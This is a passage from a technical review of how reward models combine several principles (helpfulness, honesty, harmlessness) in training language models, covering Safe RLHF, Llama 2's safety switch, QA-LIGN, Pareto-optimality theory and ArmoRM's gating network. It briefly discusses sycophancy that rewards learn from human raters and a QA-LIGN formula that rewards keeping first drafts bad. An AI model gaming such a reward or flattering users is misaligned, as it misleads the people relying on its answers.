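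Williams then used the combined scores to train policies and tested two of them with human crowdworkers, who held conversations of about five turns and chose between two replies at each turn. In 4,238 choices, the crowdworkers preferred the Llama-2-7B policy trained on separate principles to the one trained on a single preference model by a large margin. In a second comparison, with 4,281 choices, a Llama-2-7B policy trained with the much smaller GPT-2-medium preference models did about as well as the single-model policy. GPT-4-Turbo judged all the policies and also favored separate principles. The win rate for separate principles was very high for GPT-2-medium and fell as models grew, though the advantage remained significant. For Llama-2-7B, it was about equal to the human rate of wins and ties combined, partly because GPT-4-Turbo could not declare a tie. Williams concludes that the benefit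 may be smaller for frontier models.

The combination rules predicted human preferences about equally well. Williams also trained GPT-2-medium policies under different rules and had GPT-4-Turbo compare them, but the differences were indistinguishable from noise. Williams infers that the benefit comes from splitting up the principles, and that how their scores are combined matters less.

Correlated scores are one likely reason. If every score rises and falls with an answer's general quality, the mean, median and minimum all rank answers by that quality. Williams found some fairly strong correlations between principles, though the models were clearly not all detecting the same thing. Experiments by Yuan and colleagues fit this explanation. Their method keeps shifting weight during training toward scores that lag behind. On the mathematics problems, where the rewards conflicted, it raised average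 accuracy from 37.5 to 60.7 percent, though format compliance fell somewhat. On open-ended prompts, with ArmoRM's highly correlated scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, it raised the same Qwen model's average score only from 78.9 to 79.5.

The policy's small size is another likely reason. GPT-2-medium probably writes few answers that are excellent on one principle and terrible on another, and the rules disagree most on such answers. The measurement may also have hidden differences, because GPT-4-Turbo gave one overall verdict per pair, so a policy that was more honest and one that was more helpful could have won equally often. The result is good evidence that the rule doesn't matter much for small models on ordinary prompts, but weak evidence about a capable model that faces answers like P and Q.

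The clearest argument for separate scores in MORLAIF comes from its sycophancy weight. Williams found the weights for the sum by fitting the scores to human preferences with logistic regression. Only the sycophancy model, which detects flattery and undue agreement, received a negative weight, and Williams reads this as a sign that people had preferred the more sycophantic answers. A single preference model would have learned this bias without anyone noticing, whereas separate scores let a developer see it and set the weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new feedback. Changing the weight slightly lowers accuracy on the human data, as expected when the data contain the bias.

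### A limit that produces a weight

A developer can also set a limit on one score and maximize another. The developer then doesn't have to decide how many points of helpfulness a point of harm is worth. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues maximize helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness below a threshold.

Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, and then ranked answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness. One model learned a helpfulness reward $r$ and another learned a harmfulness cost $c$. Training used the safety labels to push the cost above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones, so that zero marked the boundary between them.

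To enforce the limit $d$, the algorithm uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda$ that sets the price of breaking it. In the compact notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\big]$$

At any moment $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the policy is maximizing $r - \lambda c$, a weighted sum. Dai and colleagues divide the training signal by $1+\lambda$, so the weights are $1/(1+\lambda)$ on helpfulness and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on avoiding harm. Avoiding harm has half the weight when $\lambda$ is 1 and three quarters when $\lambda$ is 3.

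The multiplier changes during training according to the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar{c}_k - d)$$

where $\bar{c}_k$ is a running average of the cost and $\alpha$ sets the speed. With $\lambda$ at 1, $\alpha$ at 0.04 and an average cost two points above the limit, $\lambda$ rises to about 1.08. Once the average falls below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks and helpfulness regains weight. The developer chooses the limit, and training finds the weight that enforces it.

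Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant. The share of answers to their test prompts that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. But each round also added new preference data, and the later rounds included prompts from deliberate attacks on the model, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the constraint alone.

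The comparison with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, is a better test of the constraint. The extreme weights improved one score but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4 still judged those policies worse than the one trained with a moving weight. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final value of $\lambda$ should make the same policy optimal. The moving weight therefore probably did better either because of how it changed during a short, imperfect training run or because a good fixed weight lay between the values tested.

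The limit applies to the average cost, which is weaker than a limit on every answer. If nine answers in ten have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, so the policy satisfies a limit of zero while giving one very harmful answer in ten. Dai and colleagues started with a constraint on every answer but replaced it because it was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods meant to close these gaps. One requires high statistical confidence that the policy is safe, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs.

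### Switches between scores

Meta used an early hand-written rule to train the chat version of Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the team had one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness, and had tagged the prompts that might provoke unsafe answers. If the prompt was tagged, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. The team rescaled the reward before training on it. Under this rule, a flat refusal and a careful, informative answer to a tagged prompt get the same reward if they are equally safe. When the prompt is untagged, the safety score has no effect on the reward once it reaches 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55 percent of all unsafe answers scored that low. The other 45 percent would have been scored on helpfulness alone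 if they had come from untagged prompts.

The jump at the threshold can also reverse the order of two answers. Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt scores 0.14 for safety and 0.05 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.14. A second answer that scores 0.16 for safety and the same for helpfulness gets a reward of only 0.05.

QA-LIGN, the rubric method by Dineen and colleagues, avoids this jump. Its judge works through 167 questions, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini drafted, in 40 groups called dimensions. There are 14 dimensions for harmlessness and 13 each for helpfulness and honesty. Forty-two of the questions are yes-or-no gates, such as whether the answer avoids giving specific steps for causing harm. If an answer fails a gate, its score for that dimension is −1. Otherwise the score is the lowest of the grades on the dimension's remaining questions, where an A is worth 1, a C is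 worth 0.1 and an F is worth −1. The average over a principle's dimensions gives that principle's score. If $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward is

$$\min\big(h_3,\ \tfrac{1}{3}(h_1 + h_2 + h_3)\big)$$

Answer P has a higher mean than Q, 0.43 to 0.37, but its reward is now −0.5, its harmlessness score. Q's reward is still its mean, so Q now ranks higher. The reward equals the harmlessness score whenever that score is lower than the average of helpfulness and honesty. The weights on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are then effectively 0, 0 and 1; otherwise, each is one third. The two formulas agree at the boundary, so a small change in a score never causes a large change in the reward.

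The gates limit the scores of unsafe answers less than they appear to. If all 14 harmlessness dimensions apply, an answer that fails one gate but earns top grades on the other 13 dimensions still gets a harmlessness score of 0.86. The judge skips questions that don't apply, so there are fewer good grades to offset the failure, but an answer that failed one of three dimensions and earned top grades on the other two would still score 0.33.

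Dineen and colleagues applied the rule to an uncensored 8-billion-parameter Llama model, already fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. They trained it on 1,600 such requests for 100 steps. They compared the rule with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. In this comparison, the preferred answers came from Meta's safety-tuned Llama and the rejected ones from the uncensored model.

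| | QA-LIGN, 100 steps | DPO, 100 steps | DPO, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, six general safety benchmarks | 18.72% | 34.85% | 18.41% |
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench (attacks designed to defeat safeguards) | 51.78% | 67.30% | 43.04% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.67% | 4.8% | 6.5% |

QA-LIGN did better than DPO with the same number of steps and refused fewer harmless requests than either version. The refusal figures come from only 200 prompts, and more than 90 percent of the prompts in the first row belong to a single benchmark, ALERT. By the researchers' formula, each QA-LIGN step also requires more than 13,000 calls to the judge, so matching the number of steps does not match the computation. Because QA-LIGN and DPO differ in their feedback, training algorithm and answer format, the results cannot show how much the combining rule contributed.

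The answer format matters because the model writes a draft, a short reflection and a revision, and training rewards improvement. If the draft's reward is $R_1$ and the revision's is a higher $R_2$, the final reward is

$$R_1 + R_2 + 10\,(R_2 - R_1) = 11R_2 - 9R_1$$

For the same revision, a worse draft therefore earns a higher reward. Dineen and colleagues report that drafts were still harmful after 100 steps and expect longer training to fix this, but the formula creates an incentive to keep drafts bad.

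QA-LIGN still combines the results of 167 questions into a single reward, so an answer that scores −0.5 on all three principles gets the same reward as P, which is helpful and honest but dangerous. The algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for a group of five responses to the same prompt, then raises or lowers the response's probability accordingly. The policy is trained on the separate results only as text, in 500 examples used before reinforcement learning to teach it to reflect on a draft.

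## Whether every Pareto-optimal policy implies weights

Under fairly general conditions, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of its average scores, however it was trained. This includes Pareto-optimal policies trained with a minimum or a veto, even though those rules can rank answers in ways that no fixed weights reproduce. A developer who knew the weights could have aimed for the same trade-off with a single reward. How far this weakens the case for separate scores depends on whether those conditions hold and whether averages are the right way to judge a policy.

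### Three answers and a coin toss

Suppose a policy must give one of three answers to a prompt and can't randomize between them. The blunt answer scores 10 for honesty and 0 for warmth, the flattering answer scores 0 and 10, and the middling answer scores 4 on both. None dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. With a weight of $w$ on honesty and $1-w$ on warmth, the blunt answer totals $10w$, the flattering one $10(1-w)$, and the middling one 4. For any $w$, either the blunt or the flattering answer totals at least 5, so no weights select the middling answer. Optimization researchers call a point on the Pareto front *supported* if some weighted sum with non-negative weights selects it, so the middling answer is *unsupported*.

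A policy that tosses a fair coin between the blunt and flattering answers averages (5, 5), which beats the middling answer's (4, 4) on both scores. If such policies are available, always giving the middling answer is no longer Pareto-optimal. Similarly, answer C about ginger tea scores 0.55 for both honesty and warmth, while a coin toss between the curt truth and the friendly falsehood averages 0.60 on each.

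A policy can reach every point on the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) by changing the odds of the toss. A set is *convex* if it contains the whole line between any two of its points, so random choice makes the set of reachable averages convex. Language models already pick their answers at random, according to the probabilities they assign. Even if a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, the set would be nearly convex over many prompts, because the model could be blunt on half of them and flattering on the rest. A limit on the KL divergence preserves convexity, since a mixture of two policies diverges from the reference model no more than the two do on average. A single network may be unable to imitate a mixture of two others, but a developer could keep both and pick one at random for each prompt.

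### The supporting hyperplane

Let $V$ be the convex set of average score vectors that the available policies can reach, and let $\mathbf{v}^*$ be the vector of a Pareto-optimal policy. Now take every vector, reachable or not, that is higher than $\mathbf{v}^*$ on all scores, and call this set $D$. No vector in $V$ belongs to $D$, because it would dominate $\mathbf{v}^*$. So $V$ and $D$ are two convex sets that don't overlap, and a standard theorem of geometry guarantees a flat boundary between them. The boundary is a line for two scores, a plane for three and a hyperplane for more. The direction at right angles to it, pointing towards $D$, supplies a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$. Because $D$ comes arbitrarily close to $\mathbf{v}^*$, the boundary passes through $\mathbf{v}^*$, and

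$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v} \;\le\; \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}^* \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{v} \text{ in } V$$

None of the weights can be negative. $D$ extends upward without limit on every score, so a negative weight would give some vectors in $D$ a lower weighted total than $\mathbf{v}^*$ and put them on the wrong side of the boundary. For the coin toss, the boundary is the line through (10, 0) and (0, 10), the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and every point on the line has a weighted total of 5.

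Conversely, a policy that maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards is Pareto-optimal if all the weights are positive, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a proof for reinforcement learning.

When the averages cover many prompts, the same weights must apply to every prompt. A policy whose weights vary by prompt is therefore usually not Pareto-optimal for these averages.

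### Policies that act over many steps

The coin toss is harder to arrange for a system that acts many times in a row, such as a robot. Researchers often require a policy to be *stationary*, meaning that the probability of each action depends only on the current state. A stationary policy can't toss a coin once at the start and stick to the result, because it would have to remember the toss. It can average the action probabilities of two other policies, but its scores are generally not the average of theirs. For more than a decade, researchers believed that the reachable set was irregular for stationary policies, and that weighted sums would miss parts of the front.

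Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, prove that the set of reachable average scores is convex. Their proof covers processes with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, policies that can choose actions at random, and no fixed end, where later rewards count for less. One way to see this is to record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The possible records form a convex set, and each average score is a fixed weighted sum of a record's entries, so the set of reachable scores is convex too. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes a weighted sum of the scores with non-negative weights, at least one of them positive.

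Choosing weights may not be enough to find a particular policy. In the example with three answers, any honesty weight above 0.5 selects the blunt answer, and any weight below 0.5 selects the flattering one. At exactly 0.5 the two tie, so choosing between them with a fair coin gives the same total as using a biased one. Lu, Herman and Yu find the same pattern in general: almost all weights lead to the corners of the reachable set, while most Pareto-optimal policies lie between corners. They add a bonus for randomness, such as entropy, which rounds the front so that each set of positive weights has exactly one best point. On four simulated robots, an algorithm with this bonus did better than earlier methods based on weighted sums, though too large a bonus lowered final performance in tests on one of them.

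The KL penalty has a similar effect on language models. Under the penalty, the ideal policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}/\beta}$ and then rescaled. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability and $\beta$ is 1, equal weights produce average scores of (4.84, 4.84). Moving the honesty weight from 0.5 to 0.51 shifts the averages to (5.27, 4.42). Without the penalty, the same change would move them to (10, 0).

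All of this describes an ideal policy, which training may not find even with the right weights. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, object that the guarantees of Lu, Herman and Yu rest on strong assumptions about randomness and numerical stability. They trained small language models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, using nine established ways of combining the three. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine improved conciseness and clarity but lowered accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B, with the same training procedure, only the plain weighted sum had this problem, and the ninth method again failed to learn.

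### Judging each answer or the average

With the coin toss, half the people who ask get a true but cold answer and the other half get a warm but false one, so nobody receives an answer that scores (5, 5). Whether the coin toss beats the middling answer depends on whether the combining rule applies to each answer's scores or to the average scores. The table uses the minimum as the combining rule.

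| Policy | Average scores | Minimum on each answer, then averaged | Minimum of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blunt | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always flattering | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Always middling | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Fair coin, blunt or flattering | (5, 5) | 0 | 5 |

If $u$ is the combining rule, multi-objective researchers call $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{r})]$ the *expected scalarized returns* and $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}])$ the *scalarized expected returns*. The two are always equal when $u$ is a weighted sum. When $u$ is the minimum, maximizing the first selects the middling answer, while maximizing the second selects the coin toss.

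Scalarized expected returns make sense when the same people experience many outcomes and gains can make up for losses, as with a transport system's travel time and pollution over a year. Expected scalarized returns fit better when a person asks one medical question and gets one answer, because an honest answer to someone else doesn't make up for a false answer to that person.

The hyperplane argument concerns average scores, so it covers the coin toss but not the policy that always gives the middling answer. No weights on the averages select that policy. QA-LIGN and the rule Meta used for Llama 2 also score each answer individually, so the policies they favor need not maximize any weighted sum of the scores. The rule causes this change in the trade-off, and a single reward model that had learned to output the minimum would lead to the same policy.

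A minimum taken on the averages does have implied weights. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that looks for them by looking for the weights at which the best achievable weighted total is lowest. In the example, the best total at honesty weight $w$ is the largest of $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. It is lowest at $w = 0.5$, where it equals 5, the coin toss's value in the last column. Safe RLHF's limit on average harm similarly has an implied weight, the Lagrange multiplier.

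### How much the weights reveal

Implied weights depend on the units of the scores. If a developer rescales honesty to run from 0 to 100 and leaves warmth on its old scale, the blunt and flattering answers tie at weights of about 0.09 for honesty and 0.91 for warmth, even though the answers have not changed. Saying that a policy gives honesty 9 percent of the weight is therefore meaningless unless the scales are also given. Where the front is smooth, the ratio of the weights gives the number of points of warmth traded for one more point of honesty.

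At a corner of the front, even this rate is uncertain. A policy that always gives the blunt answer is consistent with any honesty weight from 0.5 to 1, so an observer who sees only that policy can't tell whether its developer slightly favored honesty or cared only about honesty. A trained policy that lies below the front doesn't maximize any weighted sum with positive weights.

A weight of zero causes a different problem. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out that training a language model with a zero weight may produce a policy that is only *weakly* Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy beats it on every score. If all the weight is on honesty, an answer that scores 10 for honesty and 0 for warmth ties with one that scores 10 for honesty and 3 for warmth.

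Some Pareto-optimal policies can be selected only by weights that include a zero. Suppose the reachable averages fill a quarter circle of radius 1, with honesty on one axis and warmth on the other. The most honest point, (1, 0), is Pareto-optimal, but only a weight of 1 on honesty and 0 on warmth selects it. Near that point, giving up 0.005 points of honesty gains about 0.1 points of warmth, a rate of 20 to 1, and giving up 0.00005 gains 0.01, a rate of 200 to 1. In 1968 the operations researcher Arthur Geoffrion proposed a stricter standard, *proper efficiency*, to exclude such points. A Pareto-optimal option is properly efficient if these rates have an upper bound, meaning that any other option that gains on one score must lose at least some fixed fraction of that gain on another. In a convex set, the properly efficient points are exactly those that strictly positive weights can select.

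Lexical priority for honesty, with warmth as a tiebreaker, selects the excluded point (1, 0). Among the three answers, it selects the blunt one, just as an honesty weight of 0.6 does. One choice therefore can't distinguish an absolute priority from a moderate preference, but a series of choices can. With any positive weight on warmth, a weighted sum ranks an answer higher if it gains ten points of warmth for a small enough loss of honesty, while the lexical rule always ranks it lower.

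The weights also need not be anyone's reason for choosing the policy. In Safe RLHF, the developer chooses only a limit on harm. A committee may pick one of several finished policies by a vote, or because most members find it acceptable. Someone may regard two options as incomparable and pick one anyway. In every case, if the chosen policy is on the front, it has weights by the hyperplane argument. A critic can ask whether the chooser would endorse the rate of exchange those weights imply, but the argument is no evidence that the chooser had that rate in mind.

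### Ranking the policies that lose

A rule also ranks the options it doesn't select, and a weighted sum restricts this ranking much more than it restricts the selection. Skalse and Abate distinguish two senses in which a reward can express a task. In the weaker sense, the reward only has to make the desired policy optimal. This is easy for any stationary, deterministic policy, since we can reward each action the policy takes. In the stronger sense, the reward has to put all policies in the right order. They use the stronger sense because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to correctly rank the imperfect ones that training does find.

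They prove that, by this standard, a rule for combining average scores is equivalent to one reward only if it ranks policies as some weighted sum would. Lexical priority, the minimum of the averages and a threshold constraint don't, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. The minimum ranks the coin toss above both the blunt and the flattering answer. No single reward can do this, because the toss's expected reward is the mean of the rewards for the two answers. Computing the reward from the whole answer doesn't help, because the rule depends on how often the policy gives each answer.

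A constraint fails for a different reason. It ranks policies that meet the limit on harm by helpfulness alone, whereas a weighted sum still rewards further reductions in harm. The multiplier in Safe RLHF can therefore make the right policy optimal but misrank the policies that training produces before reaching it.

Skalse and Abate compare their result to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about groups. In their statement of it, the group and each of its members have their own utility functions and judge gambles by expected utility. If every member is indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent too. Harsanyi derived from these assumptions that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The weights might be negative unless the group must also prefer any gamble that is better for some members and worse for none. If the members are taken to be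 principles, such as honesty and warmth, the theorem becomes an argument for combining principles by weights.

The theorem doesn't apply to either version of the minimum, because each violates a different assumption. The minimum of the averages assigns 5 to the coin toss and 0 to both of its possible results, so it doesn't rank gambles by expected utility. Someone who thinks a lottery is fairer than handing a prize to one of two people violates the same assumption. The minimum on each answer does rank gambles by expected utility, but it ranks an answer that is certain to score (5, 5) above a coin toss that averages (5, 5). This violates the assumption that two options rank equally if they have the same expected scores for honesty and warmth.

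Harsanyi's assumptions are more plausible for people than for scores. A person's utility function is defined to reflect their attitude to risk. An honesty score comes from a rating scale, and nothing guarantees that an even chance of 10 or 0 is as good for honesty as a certain 5. The theorem therefore doesn't show that raw ratings should go into a weighted sum.

### The dispute over whether one reward is enough

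The best-known argument about scalar rewards was between two groups of reinforcement learning researchers. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimizes its hunger needs perception to identify nuts, memory to find them again and some social skill to mislead thieves. They add that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. They distinguish their claim from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which says that rewards can represent all goals. Their own claim is about the abilities that emerge from pursuing almost any one goal in a rich environment.

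In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward could account for learning and imitation. But they object that weighted sums miss solutions in concave regions of the Pareto front, where the front curves inward, as it does at the middling answer, and that no scalar value can represent a lexicographic ordering. They also argue that vector rewards are the general case, since a scalar is a vector with one entry. A method for vectors therefore handles both, while converting a vector to a scalar loses information.

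The point about concave regions holds when a policy must act deterministically, for instance because a company wants identical requests to get identical answers. But if policies can randomize and are judged by their averages, the front of the reachable set has no concave regions. If individual answers matter, a scalar reward can apply a minimum or another nonlinear rule to each one. The objection about lexicographic ordering holds for rankings, as Skalse and Abate's theorem confirms, though a large enough weight often selects the policy that the ordering would select.

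Attitudes to risk are harder to settle. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward which depends only on the current state and action cannot express a standard risk-averse version of an existing reward total, at least for the usual discount factors. This is compatible with Silver and colleagues' claim, because their definition lets the environment respond to the whole history, so their rewards need not depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate also allow an exception for environments that branch like a tree and give no further reward once a branch has ended. Writing a single answer is such a case, because each new token extends the text, paths never rejoin, and no reward follows once the answer is finished and scored.

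Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water and social contact. A region of the human brain may represent something like a common currency for these drives, but their relative values change with context, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is poor evidence against a scalar reward, because a scalar reward can also depend on how hungry the animal is. They also consider that an agent trained on one reward might develop separate internal rewards, much as evolution produced separate drives by selecting for reproduction alone. They reply that designing the separate rewards directly is more practical.

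Vamplew and colleagues' argument from flexibility doesn't depend on the shape of the front. It is a version of the unknown-weights case. They point out that if fuel becomes much more expensive, developers have to retrain a self-driving car that learned from a single reward, whereas a car with policies prepared for different weights can switch at once. Although each of these policies implies weights, the developer of the single-reward car still has to retrain it, and the implied weights give no way to know in advance which ones will be needed.

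## Gating networks that set the weights from the prompt

A weighted sum with fixed weights trades helpfulness for safety at the same rate on every prompt, but a question about mixing household chemicals and a request for help with an integral seem to call for different rates. A *gating network*, or gate, is a small network that takes the prompt as input and outputs the weights for that prompt. Wang and colleagues gave ArmoRM a gate because they considered fixed weights too rigid. They thought safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe answer, and helpfulness should count more when someone needs help with mathematics.

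### From a prompt to nineteen weights

ArmoRM's reward heads produce 19 scores for each answer, and the gate supplies the weights that combine them. The language model reads the prompt $x$ before the answer $y$, so it has already computed the features at the prompt's last token, $f(x)$, by the time it scores the answer. The gate passes these features through three hidden layers of 1,024 units each and produces 19 raw numbers, $z_1$ to $z_{19}$. A function called a softmax then turns the raw numbers into weights:

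$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{19} e^{z_j}}$$

The weights are always positive and add up to one. With only three heads, raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 would give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The final score is the weighted sum

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y)$$

where $r'_i$ is the score from head $i$ after a correction for length. The gate doesn't use the answer, so all answers to a prompt get the same weights.

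Nineteen linear heads combined with fixed weights are equivalent to one linear head, but a gate makes that equivalent head vary with the prompt. Nadaf (2026) had to work around this in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the inner workings of reward models. Its tools are designed to find the one direction in a model's features that raises the reward. ArmoRM has no such direction, so the library uses the average of its 19 heads by default. A single reward model could still learn the gated total if it were flexible enough.

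The ArmoRM team trained the gate last, with the language model and the heads frozen. The training data were pairs of answers from ten preference datasets, and the loss was the Bradley-Terry loss with an additional scale $\beta$:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\beta R_{\text{chosen}}}}{e^{\beta R_{\text{chosen}}} + e^{\beta R_{\text{rejected}}}}$$

The scale matters because the team had converted all ratings to a 0-to-1 range, so the totals for two answers may differ by only 0.02. Without $\beta$, the formula would give the higher-scoring answer a 50.5 percent chance of being preferred. At $\beta$'s starting value of 100, the chance is 88 percent. Training took 10,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each on a single graphics card.

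### The length correction

Most of ArmoRM's scores rise with verbosity. A gate could offset this by giving the verbosity score a negative weight, but a softmax cannot produce one. Whatever positive weights it produced, the total would be an average of scores that mostly favor long answers. The team therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each score before the gate's weights apply:

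$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is chosen so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback answers. Suppose a concise answer scores 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.40 for verbosity, and a padded version scores 0.76 and 0.80. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, subtracting $\lambda$ times verbosity gives corrected helpfulness scores of 0.62 and 0.60, so the concise answer now ranks higher.

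The correction amounts to a negative weight on verbosity. Writing out the total gives

$$R = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i(x)\,\lambda_i\Big)\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

In an example Wang and colleagues give on the model's documentation page, the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful" and the final coefficient on verbosity is −0.109, the second largest of the 19 in absolute value.

Nadaf's very small tests suggest that the length correction works. In three pairs of answers that differed in length, length had almost no effect on ArmoRM's score. ArmoRM did reward a confident tone and heavy formatting, which it has no correction for, but Nadaf tested only two pairs for each. The multiples used in the length correction are constants fitted to one dataset, so they may remove too much or too little on other kinds of prompt.

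### What the gate learns

Take a training pair, and let $\Delta_i$ be the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one on corrected score $i$. The lead in the total, $\Delta_R$, is the weighted average of these leads. Differentiating the loss shows that a training step pushes the gate's raw output for head $i$ up or down in proportion to

$$g_i(x)\,(\Delta_i - \Delta_R)$$

A head therefore gains weight on similar prompts if it gives the preferred answer a larger lead than the total score does. Suppose two heads have equal weights, and the preferred answer leads by 0.20 on safety but trails by 0.10 on helpfulness. Its lead in the total score is 0.05, so the training step raises the weight on safety and lowers the weight on helpfulness. The step is largest for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

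Training moves the gate towards the weights that best predict which answers the datasets mark as preferred. The team determined these weights only indirectly, by choosing the datasets, which contain about a million pairs. Roughly a third of the pairs come from UltraFeedback, where developers usually derive the preference label from GPT-4's ratings rather than from a separate judgment. They compare either the overall scores or the averages of the other four attributes, so on those pairs the gate learns to reproduce the formula that converts ratings into labels.

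A weight can also be useful for prediction without making sense as a priority. In the example about synonyms, the largest coefficient, 0.199, belongs to a head for code complexity. That head learned from ratings of computer code, but a list of synonyms contains no code. Its score presumably correlates with something that raters like in such answers.

A principle that people care about can also end up with little weight. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *ENCORE* that when weights are fixed across prompts and fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, training hardly changes the weight of a rule that doesn't rate preferred answers higher than rejected ones. If that weight starts near zero, it stays there. The rule may be unimportant, but its scores may also be noisy, or both answers in most pairs may comply with it. The same problem affects a gate, since a head that doesn't score the preferred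 answer higher loses weight whenever that answer has the higher total score.

If raters prefer flattery on some kinds of prompt, the gate will learn to favor it on those prompts. In Williams's MORLAIF, the sycophancy score received a negative weight, which exposed such a bias. A softmax gate can't assign negative weights, so it can only shift weight to the heads that score flattering answers highly, which is harder to notice.

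### Benchmark results since 2024

The evidence for ArmoRM's design came from *RewardBench* (2024), which averages a model's accuracy over five categories, with half weight for one that reuses older test sets. ArmoRM scored 89.0, while FsfairX, the Bradley-Terry model it was built on, scored 83.6. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model, more than 40 times as large as ArmoRM, scored 89.3. Most of ArmoRM's gain over FsfairX came from hard chat prompts, where accuracy rose from 65.1 to 76.8 percent, and reasoning, where it rose from 86.4 to 97.3 percent. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9 percent.

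The comparison can't isolate the effect of the gate. ArmoRM also has a length correction, additional preference data and heads trained on ratings. Wang and colleagues don't report results for a version with fixed weights, or for one with a single new head trained on the same features and pairs. The gain on hard chat prompts may also come from training ArmoRM's heads partly on GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 determined the correct answer for some of those prompts, which favors reward models that learned from GPT-4's preferences.

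The gated model shows little advantage over FsfairX on newer benchmarks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports results for both models on seven benchmarks. Its RewardBench scores leave out the older test sets, so they differ from the 2024 figures.

| Benchmark | What it tests | FsfairX | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Choosing the better of two answers | 84.7 | 90.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | Harder successor, mostly one good answer among four | 62.9 | 66.5 |
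| PPE Preference | Human choices between chatbots' answers | 63.1 | 60.6 |
| PPE Correctness | Answers that can be checked | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness on 49 kinds of task | 70.2 | 64.6 |
| RM-Bench | Content against style | 70.5 | 69.2 |
| JudgeBench | Correctness on difficult questions | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Average | | 67.5 | 67.4 |

ArmoRM leads only on RewardBench and its successor. It is 2.5 points behind on the benchmark of human choices, which is closest to the gate's training objective. *RewardBench 2* (2025) raises the possibility that developers tuned their models to the original RewardBench, because old and new scores are less closely linked for other groups' models than for those the paper's own researchers trained.

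ArmoRM ranked first on RewardBench at its release, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that it had fallen to 24th on the leaderboard by September 2025. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size, which the Skywork team trained on 26 million curated pairs, scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2. This shows that a reward model can be much more accurate than ArmoRM without a gate. It doesn't show that gates are useless, because the Skywork model also has a newer base model and more training data.

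These benchmarks test how well reward models rank answers, and a higher score does not necessarily lead to a better policy. In the reinforcement learning experiments in *RewardBench 2*, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, provided the reward models came from the same model family as the policy. FsfairX and ArmoRM both have scores within that range.

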